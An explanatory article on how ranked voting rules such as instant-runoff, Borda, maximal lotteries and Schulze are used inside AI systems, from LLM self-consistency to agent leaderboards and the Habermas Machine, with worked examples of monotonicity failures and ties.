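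## Ranked voting inside AI systems

Reward models and DPO behave like voting rules, whether or not anyone intended them to. Some other AI systems count ranked ballots using a rule their designers chose, though the voters are often not people.

| System | Voters | Candidates | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked self-consistency | Repeated attempts by one language model | Answers to a question | Instant-runoff voting, Borda or mean reciprocal rank |
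| Voting-as-Evaluation | Tasks | AI agents | Nine rules compared, with a preference for maximal lotteries |
| Robust lotteries | Users in several groups | Language models | A cautious version of maximal lotteries |
| Habermas Machine | Members of a discussion group | Statements of the group's view | Schulze |

### Eight attempts at one question

A language model that picks its words partly at random can answer the same question differently each time. In a common technique called self-consistency, the model answers several times and a program returns the most frequent answer, which amounts to plurality voting among the attempts.

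In *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2025) have the model end each attempt with a ranked list, usually of four or five answers, instead of a single answer. They collect eight lists per question and combine them by instant-runoff voting, the Borda count or mean reciprocal rank. Mean reciprocal rank gives an answer 1 point for first place, ½ for second, ⅓ for third and so on. Like the Borda count, it is a scoring rule and therefore monotonic.

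The experiments used eight small open models, plus GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on six sets of questions. Three sets were multiple-choice (common sense, school science and algebra) and three were open-ended (completing facts, working out dates and unscrambling words). The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Models | Majority voting | Instant-runoff | Borda | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
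| Four with 2–4 billion parameters | 60.5 | 63.5 | 63.0 | 63.7 |
| Four with 7–9 billion parameters | 70.7 | 72.9 | 72.5 | 72.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.4 | 76.3 | 76.2 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4 | 86.9 | 87.4 | 87.1 | 87.3 |

Instant-runoff voting has a higher average than Borda for all ten models, but only by about 0.4 points. Mean reciprocal rank does best for six models and instant-runoff voting for the other four. The improvement over majority voting comes from combining the ranked lists, since taking the top answer from a single list did not reliably help. The improvement shrinks to half a point for GPT-4, so it may be small for today's stronger models too.

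Wang and colleagues break ties by the model's confidence, choosing the tied answer whose words or word pieces have the highest total log-probability. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they instead ask the model to choose. On the common-sense questions, one of the models produced a tie 5.1 percent of the time under majority voting, 4.4 percent under Borda, 3.8 percent under instant-runoff voting and 2.3 percent under mean reciprocal rank. Wang and colleagues conclude that scoring rules tie less often than elimination, but in this case Borda tied more often than instant-runoff voting.

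The confidence scores violate neutrality, which matters less here than in an election because one answer is supposed to be better than the others. They may still favour short answers to open-ended questions, since every extra word lowers the total. With eight attempts and four answers, the lists alone would not always be enough to break ties fairly and efficiently, because 4 is a sum of divisors of 8 that are greater than 1 (2 + 2). With seven attempts, a fair and efficient tie-breaker exists for up to six answers.

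### A correct answer that can lose by moving up

One of the common-sense questions asks what people can do when they dance just for fun. The options are falling down (A), trip (B), fall down (C), move around (D) and celebrate (E), and the correct answer is D. The model gave these eight lists:

| Lists | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | AEDCB |
| 1 | ADECB |
| 2 | DEACB |
| 2 | EDACB |
| 1 | BDECA |

Majority voting chooses A, which has three first-place votes. Instant-runoff voting removes C, B and then E, and then D beats A by 5 to 3.

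Suppose the model had ranked D above A on the second line, making that list DAECB. C and B drop out as before, which leaves D with four lists and A and E with two each. Wang and colleagues do not specify how to break a tie for last place, but suppose confidence scores are used here too. If the model is most confident in E, A drops out and both of its lists go to E, which ties with D at four. E then wins on its confidence score, and D, the correct answer, loses because one list ranked it higher.

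By contrast, under both scoring rules (Borda and mean reciprocal rank), D and E tie on the original lists, and D wins alone after the change.

With only eight lists, instant-runoff voting can violate monotonicity only if there is a tie somewhere. If the raised winner loses without a tie, it must finish with at most three lists, and raising it must have changed which answer dropped out at some stage. Changing one list can bring two other answers level but cannot reverse their order, so at least two lists must have moved to the winner. Before the raise, the winner therefore had at most one list at that stage, and the answer that dropped out had none. No other answer can have fewer than none, so the raise could not have made a different answer drop out without a tie.

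With three answers, seventeen is the smallest number of lists that allows a failure without ties. Suppose the answer that originally drops out has e first places:

1. The other two have at least e + 1 each, so there are at least 3e + 2 lists.
2. After the change, the answer that drops out instead has at most e − 1. The first answer can therefore finish with at most 2e − 1 lists.
3. This must be more than half of the total, so there are at most 4e − 3 lists.

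Both limits can hold only if e is at least 5, so there must be at least 17 lists. This means the seventeen-ballot example is as small as possible.

### What accuracy leaves untested

Ranked lists from a language model are evidence about which answer is correct, so a program that miscounts them treats nobody unfairly. A monotonicity failure means that evidence for an answer leads the program to reject it.

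Accuracy alone cannot show whether a voting rule is monotonic, because it compares the result of one count with the correct answer, while monotonicity compares the results of two counts. A program that always chose option A would be monotonic but usually wrong. A monotonicity failure can even improve accuracy if extra support makes an incorrect winner lose.

A direct test could use the lists that the experiment already produced:

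1. For each question, save the lists, the confidence scores and the winner.
2. Move the winner up on one or more lists, keeping the other answers in the same order, and recount with the same confidence scores.
3. Repeat this for every possible combination of moves, and record whether the winner ever loses.

Eight lists of five answers give at most 5⁸ = 390,625 versions, and the dance question has only 144, so a computer can check every version without running the model again. For open-ended questions, the test should also add the winner to lists that omit it. Borda and mean reciprocal rank should never fail the test, so they would help check the program. It would be worth reporting separately how often a correct answer can lose and, with more than eight lists, how often the failure depends on a tie.

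Such a test would measure how many questions are vulnerable, much as researchers do with real elections, but not how often a model's lists actually change in the harmful way. To measure that, researchers would have to compare lists from before and after a change that made the model favour the winner more, such as further training.

### Tasks as voters

The harm a monotonicity failure does to candidates is more obvious when they are AI systems. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) treats each task as a voter that ranks the agents by how well they perform it. Only the order counts, so a game score and a running time don't have to be put on the same scale.

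This proposal is partly an alternative to Elo, the chess rating system, which near-copies of a competitor can distort. In one example, agent A beats C 90 percent of the time, but if the competition includes ten copies of a third agent, B, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63 percent of the time.

If the voting rule is not monotonic, an agent can fall in the overall ranking because it overtook a rival on one task. Its developer would then do better not to improve it on that task. Lanctot and colleagues compare nine rules by whether they elect Condorcet winners, resist clones and give consistent results when sets of tasks are combined, and by how long they take to compute. They do not include monotonicity, which would have counted against single-winner STV and also against maximal lotteries, the rule they favour.

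If the seventeen ballots were tasks, agent A would lose probability in the maximal lottery by improving on the two tasks where it came second to B. Lanctot and colleagues turn the lottery into a ranking by putting every agent with a positive probability in the top tier, then removing those agents and repeating the calculation for the rest. All three agents are in the top tier before and after the change, so the ranking would not show this failure. The tiers also leave agents in a cycle tied, which is reasonable for a leaderboard but doesn't help someone who has to choose one agent.

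### A different property called monotonicity

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, apply maximal lotteries to votes from LMArena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. When they pooled all the votes, the maximal lottery gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a probability of 1, although the model performed noticeably worse with users of some languages. They therefore propose robust lotteries, which maximise the worst expected margin across a set of margin matrices, such as the matrices for each language and all their mixtures. On the same data, the robust lottery divided the probability among four models.

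Khalaf and colleagues list monotonicity among the properties of robust lotteries, but they use the word to mean that enlarging the set of matrices cannot improve the guaranteed result. One of their examples shows how this differs from monotonicity in voting rules. Among English-speaking users, model 1 beats models 2 and 3, and model 2 beats model 3. Among Spanish-speaking users, model 1 beats model 2, model 2 beats model 3, and model 3 beats model 1. Every win is by 80 percent to 20.

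For the English-speaking users alone, always choosing model 1 guarantees winning at least half of the comparisons against any opponent. If the lottery must also cover the Spanish-speaking users, the best lottery chooses model 1 with probability ⅔ and model 2 with probability ⅓, which guarantees winning only 40 percent. The guarantee falls because the lottery has to cover more possibilities, even though no user has changed their mind about any model.

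This property does not imply monotonicity in the voting sense, which robust lotteries violate. If the set contains only one matrix, the robust lottery is an ordinary maximal lottery, and maximal lotteries violate monotonicity.

### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind developed to help small groups, usually of five people, agree on a statement about a political question.

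1. Each member privately writes an opinion, and a language model uses the opinions to write many candidate statements.
2. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the statements, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings.
3. The members rank the leading statements themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
4. The members criticise the winner, and the machine repeats the process with their criticisms.

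Tessler and colleagues describe the rule in their article only as resistant to clones. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, identify it from the supplement as the Schulze method and confirm that it counts both the predicted and the human rankings. Resistance to clones matters because a language model working from the same five opinions is likely to write several similar statements. *Habermas Machine*, an explanatory post on the forum LessWrong, gives resistance to strategic voting as a second reason for using the method. That resistance can only be partial, since the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies to the Schulze method once a fixed order breaks its ties.

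The Schulze method is a better choice than instant-runoff voting mainly because of how it treats compromises. Suppose two members rank three statements ABC, two rank them CBA and one ranks them BAC. B beats both A and C by 3 to 2, so the Schulze method elects it. Instant-runoff voting eliminates B first and elects A, which two of the five members like least, a poor result for a system meant to find common ground. Both rules resist clones, and monotonicity makes little difference in a group of five, where instant-runoff voting can violate it only if there is a tie, for the same reason as with eight lists. Monotonicity would matter more in larger groups, and Tessler and colleagues think their approach could in theory work for hundreds of people.

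The Schulze method can also tie with five voters. If two rank the statements ABC, two rank them BCA and one ranks them CAB, A and B both win. The article's method section gives no tie-breaking rule, although the machine must return one statement. Schulze devotes a separate chapter to breaking ties. A fair and efficient tie-breaker is possible for five people and four statements, because 5 is a prime number larger than 4.

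When members rank the statements themselves, the monotonicity of the Schulze method guarantees that a member cannot make a winning statement lose by ranking it higher and changing nothing else. In the simulated election, this guarantee applies only to the rankings that the reward model predicts. If a member rewrites their opinion to support a statement more strongly, the language model may write different candidate statements and the reward model may change its predictions in unexpected ways, and the Schulze method cannot correct for either.

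### When AI agents do the ranking

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) still describes the Habermas Machine as a simulated election and gives the Schulze method as an example of a suitable rule. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) go further by letting AI agents take part on people's behalf. On their public platform, each user's agent learns the user's views in an interview, joins discussions, writes candidate statements and ranks them. The Schulze method then determines the winning statement. The platform had 159 agents and 140 discussions when they analysed it.

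These ballots may reflect the language models as much as the users. Low and colleagues found that opinions the agents wrote on their own were more alike than opinions based on an interview about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions the agents wrote on their own began with the same phrase.

Discussions have no rounds, so an agent can add a statement after others have submitted their rankings. The platform inserts the new statement at the median rank of each existing ranking and recalculates the winner. The new statement can win immediately from this position, which Low and colleagues call unbiased. Suppose seventeen agents have ranked A, B and C as in the seventeen-ballot example, and the platform inserts D in second place on every ballot. D is then above A on every ballot that did not rank A first, so it beats A by 11 to 6. For the same reason, it beats B by 11 to 6 and C by 12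 to 5. D becomes the Condorcet winner and the group's consensus statement, although no agent has chosen to rank it above anything.

This cannot happen in the same way if the number of existing statements is even and the new one goes exactly in the middle. Half of the others are then above it on every ballot, so it cannot beat them all. With an odd number, D can stay in the lead until enough agents review their rankings. Monotonicity does not prevent this, because it does not require any agent to put D in the lead.
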